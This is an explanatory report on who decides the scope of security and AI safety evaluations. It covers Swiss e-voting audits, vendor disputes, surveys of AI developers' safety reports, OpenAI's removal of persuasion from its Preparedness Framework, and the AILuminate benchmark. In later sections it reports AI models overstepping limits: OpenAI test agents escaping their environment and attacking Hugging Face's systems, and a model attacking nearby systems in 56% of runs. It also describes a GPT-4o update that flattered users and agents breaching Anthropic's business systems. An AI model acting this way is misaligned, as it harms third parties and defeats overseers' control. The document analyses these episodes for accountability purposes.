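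The 2022 ordinance requires these examiners to cover the mathematical design, the software, the security of the infrastructure and its operation, and protection against break-ins. The cantons remain responsible for having independent examiners review the operator's system for managing information security. They must also run a permanent bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. Even a system with full proofs may serve no more than 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities.

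The new rules changed who chose the examiners for everything an intrusion test leaves out. Previously, the operator could commission those other examinations itself, and they had failed to catch the flaws. The rules did not take the decision about the intrusion test's scope away from Swiss Post, because the authorities had also set the scope in 2019.

The Chancellery started hiring examiners in July 2021, before the new rules took effect, according to its page *Examination of systems*. It published its latest reports in May 2026. In the first reports, examiners found that the system was much better than in 2019 but still had flaws in its mathematical design, according to Swissinfo's *Experts say Swiss e-vote system is improved, but not perfect*. In a June 2025 report for the Chancellery, examiners of the software found one minor problem and some missing documentation, but nothing major.

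The Chancellery also hired Orange Cyberdefense, whose SCRT team carried out an intrusion test published in January 2026. This time the testers could see all the source code and documentation, and they reported two vulnerabilities. Under the new rules, another team examined the cantons' own computers and procedures on site. These had been off limits in 2019, when the organisers argued that the computers should be checked this way. The team interviewed staff, read documents and watched a full test ballot. It assessed 171 criteria in four cantons and reported one failure to comply to the Federal Chancellery.

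Fewer serious findings could mean that the system has improved or that the examiners are looking less hard. Improvement seems more likely here, because examiners can now study the parts that had the worst flaws, and outsiders can still look for anything they miss.

Swiss Post still runs its own public tests, with a wider scope than before. Since 2021 it has also let participants examine the source code and some back-end systems that they cannot reach directly, according to its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024). The 2024 test produced one confirmed finding, of low severity. For the July 2026 test, Swiss Post (2026) gave 20 selected testers extra options. It received 85 reports and confirmed six, rating one "high", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

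Swiss Post's bug bounty now also pays for reports of flaws in the code. In the last months of 2021, the company paid €27,250 for eight reports on the source code and the mathematical design, according to *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021). That is more than ten times what it paid for the 2019 intrusion test, which accepted no reports of this kind.

### Two commercial disputes

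The Swiss rules were public, so anyone could criticise them. Disputes between companies are harder for outsiders to judge.

In 2013 the casino operator Affinity Gaming hired the security firm Trustwave to investigate a theft of credit card data. Trustwave's job was to find out how the break-in had happened and stop it, not to run a penetration test. Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach. Affinity later hired a second firm, Mandiant, which found that intruders still had access, according to a complaint Affinity filed in December 2015. The complaint also accused Trustwave of examining only a small part of Affinity's systems, SecurityWeek reported.

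Trustwave denied wrongdoing, according to Security Affairs' *A Las Vegas Casino sues IT security firm Trustwave*. A federal judge allowed Affinity's claims of fraud and breach of contract to proceed, according to Stein Mitchell's *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*. The judge decided only that the accusations could support a lawsuit if they were true. If Affinity's account is right, the broad assurance Trustwave gave after its narrow search was a bigger problem than the narrowness of the search.

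In October 2026 Anthropic had a different kind of dispute with Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based security tools. Cathedral had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours.

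Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on Washington Post reporting. The parts it reached held some customers' contact details, but Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models or the models themselves. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

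Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security, not fully following the bug bounty's rules, and not honestly disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Each company had a commercial reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs its customers' trust.

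In the reported statements, Anthropic did not name the rule that Cathedral allegedly broke, so it has not been established that the dispute was about scope. Cathedral went through other companies' software, which bug bounties often exclude, but the rule may instead have covered how much data a researcher may look at or what they must report afterwards. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

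## What surveys of AI developers' safety reports find missing

Unlike the organisers of the Swiss test, AI developers seldom publish a list of what they decided not to test. Researchers therefore make their own list of failure categories, check many developers' reports against it and count the gaps. The count can show that an omission is common, but it depends on the researchers' list and doesn't show why a developer left something out.

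### Harms to society

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven categories: bias, sensitive content such as toxic language, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A report scored 0 in a category if it gave no information, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Several reviewers cross-checked the scores.

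Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers by category, so a paper on bias was included because it measured bias, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every category it skipped.

Developers covered working conditions least, in only 12% of their reports. Outsiders hardly covered them either, since only the developer knows how many people it hired, where, and for which tasks. Outsiders also lack the developer's information on energy use and training costs. They did cover much of what developers left out on bias, sensitive content and uneven performance, which they can measure by using the model. But they concentrated on popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and gave far less attention to models for less widely used languages.

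Developers also report less about the environment than they used to. Their average score in that category was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later, though the earlier figure is based on only four models. Scores for bias fell less steadily, reaching a low of 0.23 in late 2024 and partly recovering to 1.09 a year later. Different companies release models in different quarters, which could explain some of these changes, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 2 in 2023 and 1 for Llama 4 in 2025, though it kept the top score on the environment.

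In September 2025 the researchers interviewed people who work for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing so that they wouldn't look bad. Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. The scores measure only how fully a developer reported a test, not whether the test was any good.

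Some of the same researchers later built *Evaluation Cards*, which gathers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. In safety tests, that party was usually an outsider, and developers were the only source for 0.8% of pairs. This offers limited reassurance because the figures cover only tests that somebody ran and published.

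### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

Reuel and colleagues did not score reporting on biological weapons, which developers treat as one of the gravest dangers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how three reports from spring 2025 covered the subject: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked what developers reported about each test against *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of what developers should disclose about such tests. Twenty-three experts, some from AI companies, advised on the checklist.

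For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three had helped write the checklist they used to grade the reports.

At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 items, but none met the other seven. Individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI's account of one laboratory test at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied, and no test in Google DeepMind's report met more than five of 19.

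Some of the missing details would change how a reader interprets the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close enough on the other three that the difference could be chance. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favours the model.

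OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would not have seen that o3 had improved. However, SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote the report, so this looks more like bad luck than concealment.

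Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were more detailed than most. The checklist also covers only tests with set questions, so it leaves out, for example, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model.

### Who did the testing

An evaluation report may describe a test in detail but include little about the testers. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed six features that every evaluation report should state. They scored 20 reports written by developers and outside assessors from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

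| Feature | What the report should state | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators tested and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to correct it | 1.10 |
| Testers | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | What the testers could use, including time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the testers | 0.15 |

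Of the six, scope scored highest, but a report could score well on it by describing what the evaluators tested, without listing what they left out. Integrity scored lowest. Only three reports gave any details about how the testers were selected, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, mostly about people recruited for comparison with the model. In the Gujarat experiment, arrangements of this kind made the difference between honest and false readings.

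The scale is coarse, and the researchers picked the reports by hand, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. They scored openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. They found little outside pressure to do better. Only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for evaluators to disclose their access and resources.

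A report may also cover only the model, even when people use it inside an AI agent with added tools such as a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only four had a system card for the agent itself. Most of the 30 came with no information about safety evaluations.

### Which companies report dangerous abilities

The most recent survey is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' questionnaire answers, sorted under 37 indicators. One indicator covers pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, hacking, automated AI research and deception. This indicator has no grade of its own, because seven outside experts grade indicators in groups and decide for themselves how much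 weight to give each indicator.

In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers six indicators. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For the latest models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the staff found no mention of any test for biological, chemical or hacking risks.

Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same gaps in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition. Meta's reporting improved. It claimed it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with biological or chemical weapons, but gave no details. For its 2026 model, Muse Spark, it described the tests and methods and assigned a risk level.

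The institute admits it has trouble telling companies that hide their safety work from companies that don't do any. It also notes that China has no binding national rule that deals explicitly with such dangers, and that Chinese companies tend to follow official standards instead of making public promises, though this can't explain the case of Mistral, a French company.

Even the best-graded companies left things out. One expert complained that there was "no discussion of how risks are chosen". According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations, and companies said little about the risks of using a model internally before releasing it.

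California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. Each developer makes these assessments under its own safety framework, so it keeps much of its control over their scope.

The surveys also rank the same companies differently. Meta had one of the highest averages for reporting social harms, 1.18 out of 3, while Anthropic averaged only 0.51. On dangerous abilities, Anthropic is among the leaders and Meta is behind. The surveys cover different years, but the rankings probably differ mainly because the researchers looked for different harms, so a survey's scope can change which companies rank highest.

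### From results to conclusions

In 2025, developers' safety reports often described tests without explaining why the results supported the developer's safety claim. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was still below the danger level. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than an earlier model on three simulated computer networks, but did not give the scores. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they studied specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

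Without that information, readers can't tell how much a choice of method matters. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts at each task, and got about 0.72. Either figure could be reasonable, depending on whether a real user could try again and pick the best answer. A developer that announces its danger level and the number of attempts in advance can't choose between the two figures afterwards.

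The 2026 system cards do better at connecting evidence to conclusions. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below its "Critical" level for hacking because the model could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on well-protected real software. This tells readers roughly what would have changed the decision. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tied its experts' ratings to its conclusion about new weapons.

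Other conclusions still rest on judgements that outsiders can't check. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, partly because the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy, based this judgement on talking to employees and watching their work. The judgement may well be correct. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but assigned no level of risk, so readers had to judge the risk themselves.

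### Before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report test results from before and after adding these safeguards. Both are needed because testing without safeguards shows what a model could do for someone who gets around them or steals the model, while testing with them shows how well they work.

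The researchers, at the non-profit FAR.AI, illustrated this with four models. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for it to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
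| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o combined high knowledge with weak refusals, because its knowledge result was similar to o1's, and o1's refusal result was similar to Claude's and Gemini's. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so the first column is a rough substitute for a proper test. They also stressed that this was a demonstration and not a formal safety evaluation.

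A review of company reports found that OpenAI had published results from both before and after safeguards were applied to o1. Anthropic had published only results from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results from after them for Gemini 1.5. Meta has since reported both for Muse Spark, rating its chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Readers given only the second rating could not have seen how much it depended on the safeguards.

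### Does silence mean a bad result?

The researchers recorded whether a developer reported on a harm but not how badly its model did, so the surveys can't show whether developers leave out results that would embarrass them.

A missing category can have many innocent explanations. People at AI developers told Reuel and colleagues that good tests do not exist for most social harms and that they lacked the staff to design them. One non-profit developer struggled to work out its environmental impact because companies that rent out computing power may refuse to disclose where their data centres are. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed records of a test might reveal hazardous information. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which can then repeat memorised answers. But these two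 risks do not explain why a whole category is missing.

Sometimes a developer's other reports show that it knew how to report what it left out. Google gave some environmental information for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, its models that anyone can download, but none for its main commercial models, Gemini 1.0 to 2.5, which it released over the same period. It may have left the information out to avoid criticism, or to keep rivals from learning how much computing power it had used for Gemini.

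Cost is also a poor explanation for some gaps. Google DeepMind could have added the experts' scores to its biology results for almost nothing, since other researchers had already published most or all of them. It left them out everywhere, which fits carelessness as well as it fits a motive. Including them only where Gemini did worse than the experts would have been strong evidence of a motive.

Outsiders could test this better by measuring every developer's models on every harm, then comparing the harms each developer reported with those it skipped. For example, if models from developers that don't report on bias were no more biased than the rest, those developers would probably not be hiding bad results. If their models were more biased, the developers might be hiding bad results, or they might never have tested for bias and so never fixed it. Either way, a missing result would be a warning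 to users, much as it was for investors when American companies left new acquisitions out of their assessments.

Readers can't tell concealment from neglect unless they know whether the developer had seen the result before leaving it out. A developer could settle this by publishing its list of planned tests in advance. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for all 635 tests in the collection, though the scheme was new. An outside assessor could also check the developer's internal records, if the developer let the assessor publish its findings.

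For now, the most direct evidence of motive comes from the two interviewees who said that companies avoid awkward subjects, though they were talking about bias and the environment, not weapons. Fear of embarrassment can also make companies test more. Other interviewees said that companies examine toxic content closely because it could damage their reputation, and developers reported toxic content more consistently than any other category. Motives are easier to examine when a company announces an exclusion and explains why, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its list of tracked harms.

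## How OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked harms

OpenAI announced this exclusion on 15 April 2025 and gave reasons, so outsiders can check the decision against the company's own criteria and against later events. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had not tested for that before release.

### The list in 2023 and 2025

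In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The company also formed a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the work, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA's archive of AI policies.

OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each of the framework's four tracked categories, and could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. In the persuasion category, medium meant the model's writing was about as convincing as typical human writing, and critical meant the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

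OpenAI rated several models medium risk for persuasion. In 2024 it compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI decided that its text had just crossed into medium risk. OpenAI later gave o1 and GPT-4.5 the same rating. The company's rules would have blocked the release of any of these models if it had been rated one level higher.

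Version 2 of the framework, in April 2025, rearranged the list.

| Category in 2023 | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical threats tracked; nuclear and radiological threats a research category |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; acting alone over long periods and self-replication research categories |
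| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI tests every major new model for the tracked categories and must have safeguards ready if the model crosses a threshold. Research categories are dangers that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study them and develop better tests. It did not make persuasion a research category either, although the research category for long-range autonomy covers a small part of it, a model's ability to deceive people as part of a cyberattack.

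### Persuasion against the five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI removed persuasion from the list without publishing an assessment against each criterion, so readers have to infer its reasoning.

A risk is plausible if someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm. It isn't difficult to trace such a path for persuasion. A government could use a model to spread a false rumour about a minority through millions of personal conversations, and people could die in the violence that followed. The later steps depend on what many other people decide to do, but the path only has to be possible to meet the criterion.

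Persuasion does poorly on measurability, which requires a test that closely tracks a capability's potential for severe harm. OpenAI had been rating its models for persuasion since 2024, so it clearly had tests. But changing an answer in a survey is very different from joining a riot, so a high score on a survey test is weak evidence that a model could start one.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A campaign that swung a national election would not count unless it also caused harm on that scale. OpenAI mainly cited this criterion to explain why it excluded persuasion. But the 2023 framework had a similar threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in losses or severe harm to "many individuals", and OpenAI still included persuasion in it.

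The answer also depends on whether harms to separate people are added together. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) shows how many people could be affected. If, hypothetically, a badly behaved chatbot talked one in 10,000 of those users into seriously injuring themselves, that would be 100 people a week and more than 5,000 a year, though no single event would look like a catastrophe. The framework does not specify whether this kind of harm counts.

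A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Persuasion probably qualifies, even though propaganda and fraud are old, because nobody in 2021 could have afforded to hold a separate, well-informed conversation with each of ten million voters.

The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy it. Influence campaigns usually work slowly, and journalists, platforms and governments can respond while a campaign is under way. Although persuasion can contribute to outcomes that are hard or impossible to undo, such as an election result or a death, OpenAI has a reasonable case that most uses of it don't meet this criterion.

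OpenAI's conclusion is defensible, since a capability has to meet all five criteria. But OpenAI applied the criteria less strictly to self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It tracks self-improvement because faster progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", a path to harm at least as indirect as the one from persuasion. A good reason to track it anyway is that a company that lost control of its models would arguably face every other danger on the list as well. But that is a judgement about importance, which the five criteria do not settle.

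OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with its treatment of persuasion. OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so that category is also hard to measure. But it kept nuclear weapons as a category for further research, and it could have done the same with persuasion.

### From a test before release to monitoring afterwards

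OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed what would replace tracking persuasion. The company restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, contains rules on manipulation. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations, which are secret attempts to steer public opinion.

OpenAI argued in the framework that many problems of AI persuasion need societal solutions. It mentioned its work on a technical standard for recording the origin of images and other media, and its support for state laws on the same subject. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a way to spread its messages, and no test of a model can reveal these. A model that writes convincing essays is also useful to honest people, so a high score would not by itself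 show that OpenAI should withhold it.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the downgrade looked like a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Critics could also point to the medium ratings OpenAI had given its own recent models.

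Those ratings are limited evidence, because OpenAI allowed release at medium, and version 2 dropped the low and medium levels for every category because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in its decisions. But the ratings did show how close the models were to the high level. Once persuasion was outside the framework, OpenAI no longer had to publish a rating for it, and the public lost a regular measure of whether new models were getting closer to high.

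Under OpenAI's old rules, a high rating for persuasion stopped a model's release. Persuasion results no longer block a release, and OpenAI instead looks for people who are misusing a released model and closes their accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October 2026 post about "false front" operations that the company had disrupted.

Monitoring can catch things that a test cannot, such as a new kind of campaign, but that does not justify dropping the test. OpenAI uses both monitoring and testing for cyberattacks. Monitoring works only on models that OpenAI runs itself. In August 2025 the company released two models that anyone could download, and it cannot see what people do with them on their own computers.

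### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explained what had gone wrong. In training, the company had started to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought this new reward had weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check.

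Before release, the update did well on automated tests, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called that decision wrong. It also wrote that its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the checks.

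Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have prevented this, so it would be unfair to blame the episode on the April decision. The old persuasion tests measured whether a model could change someone's opinion when it tried, but the problem with the update was that it confirmed opinions people already held. A change in a chatbot's manner also might not have counted as a new model requiring the full set of tests.

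The episode counts against the idea that a developer's knowledge of its own system will lead it to test for the right things. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had discussed it internally and had testers who sensed a problem. But it had no score for sycophancy to weigh against its favourable scores, so it based its decision on the favourable ones.

### The tests that OpenAI added later

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release checks. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the main version scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, down nearly two-thirds from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

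Tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide followed in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The table shows how often each version behaved as OpenAI wanted in hard test conversations, as reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

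| Subject of the conversation | Previous GPT-5 | October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These improvements are large, but part of them may come from how OpenAI built the tests. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it had chosen cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. An old model will score badly on questions picked because old models got them wrong, and almost any different model would do somewhat better. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also decided what counted as a good response, and according to its *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, other AI models graded the answers in its standard safety tests.

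OpenAI has continued testing in this area. The contents list of its October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a mental health benchmark and a set of tests in which simulated users push the model towards bad behaviour over a conversation.

The new tests examine how a chatbot affects the person using it, which the old persuasion category did not cover. But they remain outside the Preparedness Framework, which sets no score on them that would stop a release. They also do not measure whether someone could use the model to manipulate other people, the danger OpenAI had stopped tracking.

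### Manipulation returns under another name

Harmful manipulation reappeared in an OpenAI document in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This second framework explains how OpenAI complies with a Californian law and with the European Union's code of practice, which requires developers to assess harmful manipulation among other risks. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples include influence operations and election interference.

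The second framework has a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. If persuasion had failed to qualify in 2025 only because the bar was too high, one might expect OpenAI to have set thresholds for it in the second framework.

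The document describes three tiers of capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is new. The company repeats that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. Nobody has a well-established way to connect a persuasion score to deaths or financial losses, but OpenAI had rated several models for persuasion in 2024 and early 2025, and it would have had more to build on if it had continued.

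Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Two months later, the company included manipulation tests in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and placed the model below that threshold.

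DeepMind thus also required that a harm be severe, and still thought manipulation worth testing for before release. Its tests may not track severe harm any better than OpenAI's did. But it now has a published threshold, and if a later model crosses it, the company will have to explain its response.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At about the same time, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to both on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover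 training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite.

This failure happened because OpenAI's safeguards covered too few conditions, not because a harm was missing from its list. Cybersecurity had been on the list since 2023. The company had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, and had not applied it every time a model used tools. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

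The day before the announcement, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Those are the three tracked categories, and the spokesperson mentioned no one responsible for persuasion. This suggests that a category could stay off the list after the reasons for dropping it no longer apply, because it may be nobody's job to propose restoring it.

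On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level, the first to do so. Still using the existing framework, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI has since published a good deal about safety. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to turn them into fixed practice. It updated the Model Spec in October. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described the first assessments by outsiders working inside the company, and *Managing frontier AI risk* explained OpenAI's precautions from training to release.

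The list of harms seems not to have changed. OpenAI's safety posts from early October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has the same three tracked categories. The changes OpenAI has announced so far concern how and when it guards against harms already on the list.

### Should the developer choose?

The strongest arguments for letting a developer choose its own categories are that it knows the system best, can change its tests quickly and can keep dangerous details secret. OpenAI's record gives limited support to each argument.

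OpenAI's knowledge helped it assess Astra. The model got a perfect score on an existing test of whether it could attack software with known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. An outsider without early access to the model could not have run this test before release.

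Knowing a model well isn't enough to decide which harms to track. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have full access to their own models and large safety teams, yet within six months they made opposite decisions about tracking manipulation. They disagreed about how serious the harm is and whether an imperfect test is better than none. People outside the companies can reasonably have a say in both questions.

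OpenAI has responded quickly when something went wrong in public. It began to withdraw the sycophantic update within three days. After the Hugging Face incident, it took only a few weeks to build a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack nearby systems instead. No regulator could have built that test so quickly. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

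OpenAI has been slower to reconsider the list itself. It added emotional reliance to its standard tests about six months after the sycophancy episode. It put manipulation back in a public framework after 13 months, in a document written to comply with the law. The promised rewrite had not appeared three months after the announcement. Speed is therefore a good reason to let developers add tests whenever they like, but a weaker reason to let them remove categories, since nothing about persuasion in April 2025 required a quick decision.

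OpenAI has always been able to publish its list of categories without giving anything dangerous away. The contents of a test sometimes do need to stay secret. For example, OpenAI could not safely publish the two flaws that Astra had found before the software's makers had fixed them. But most persuasion tests are not very sensitive. They involve political essays and survey questions, and OpenAI used to publish the results.

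The developer's interest in the outcome weighs against these advantages. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, its models were one level below the point at which it would have had to hold them back. That looks suspicious, and an outsider with no stake in the release would not have faced the same temptation. Yet OpenAI kept cybersecurity and biological weapons on the list, although both were likely to burden it more, and the cybersecurity category did later delay Astra. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid inconvenient results, it would have had more reason to remove those two. It may well have believed its reasons, but it applied the criteria alone and published no assessment of persuasion against each of them.

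## How the AILuminate benchmark's results change when attacks are added

OpenAI decided alone which harms to track. For AILuminate, a standard safety test for chatbots, companies and universities chose the harms together through MLCommons, a non-profit consortium. MLCommons has run the test both with plain requests and with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The harms were almost the same in both cases, so the results show how much a safety score depends on the attacks.

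### Twelve harms chosen by consensus

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group chose the benchmark's harm categories by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA took part, so developers had a say, but none of them could decide the list alone. The group did not ask the public for comments.

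MLCommons agreed on twelve categories for AILuminate: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons that kill indiscriminately, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy, sexual content, and specialised advice on money, health, law or voting.

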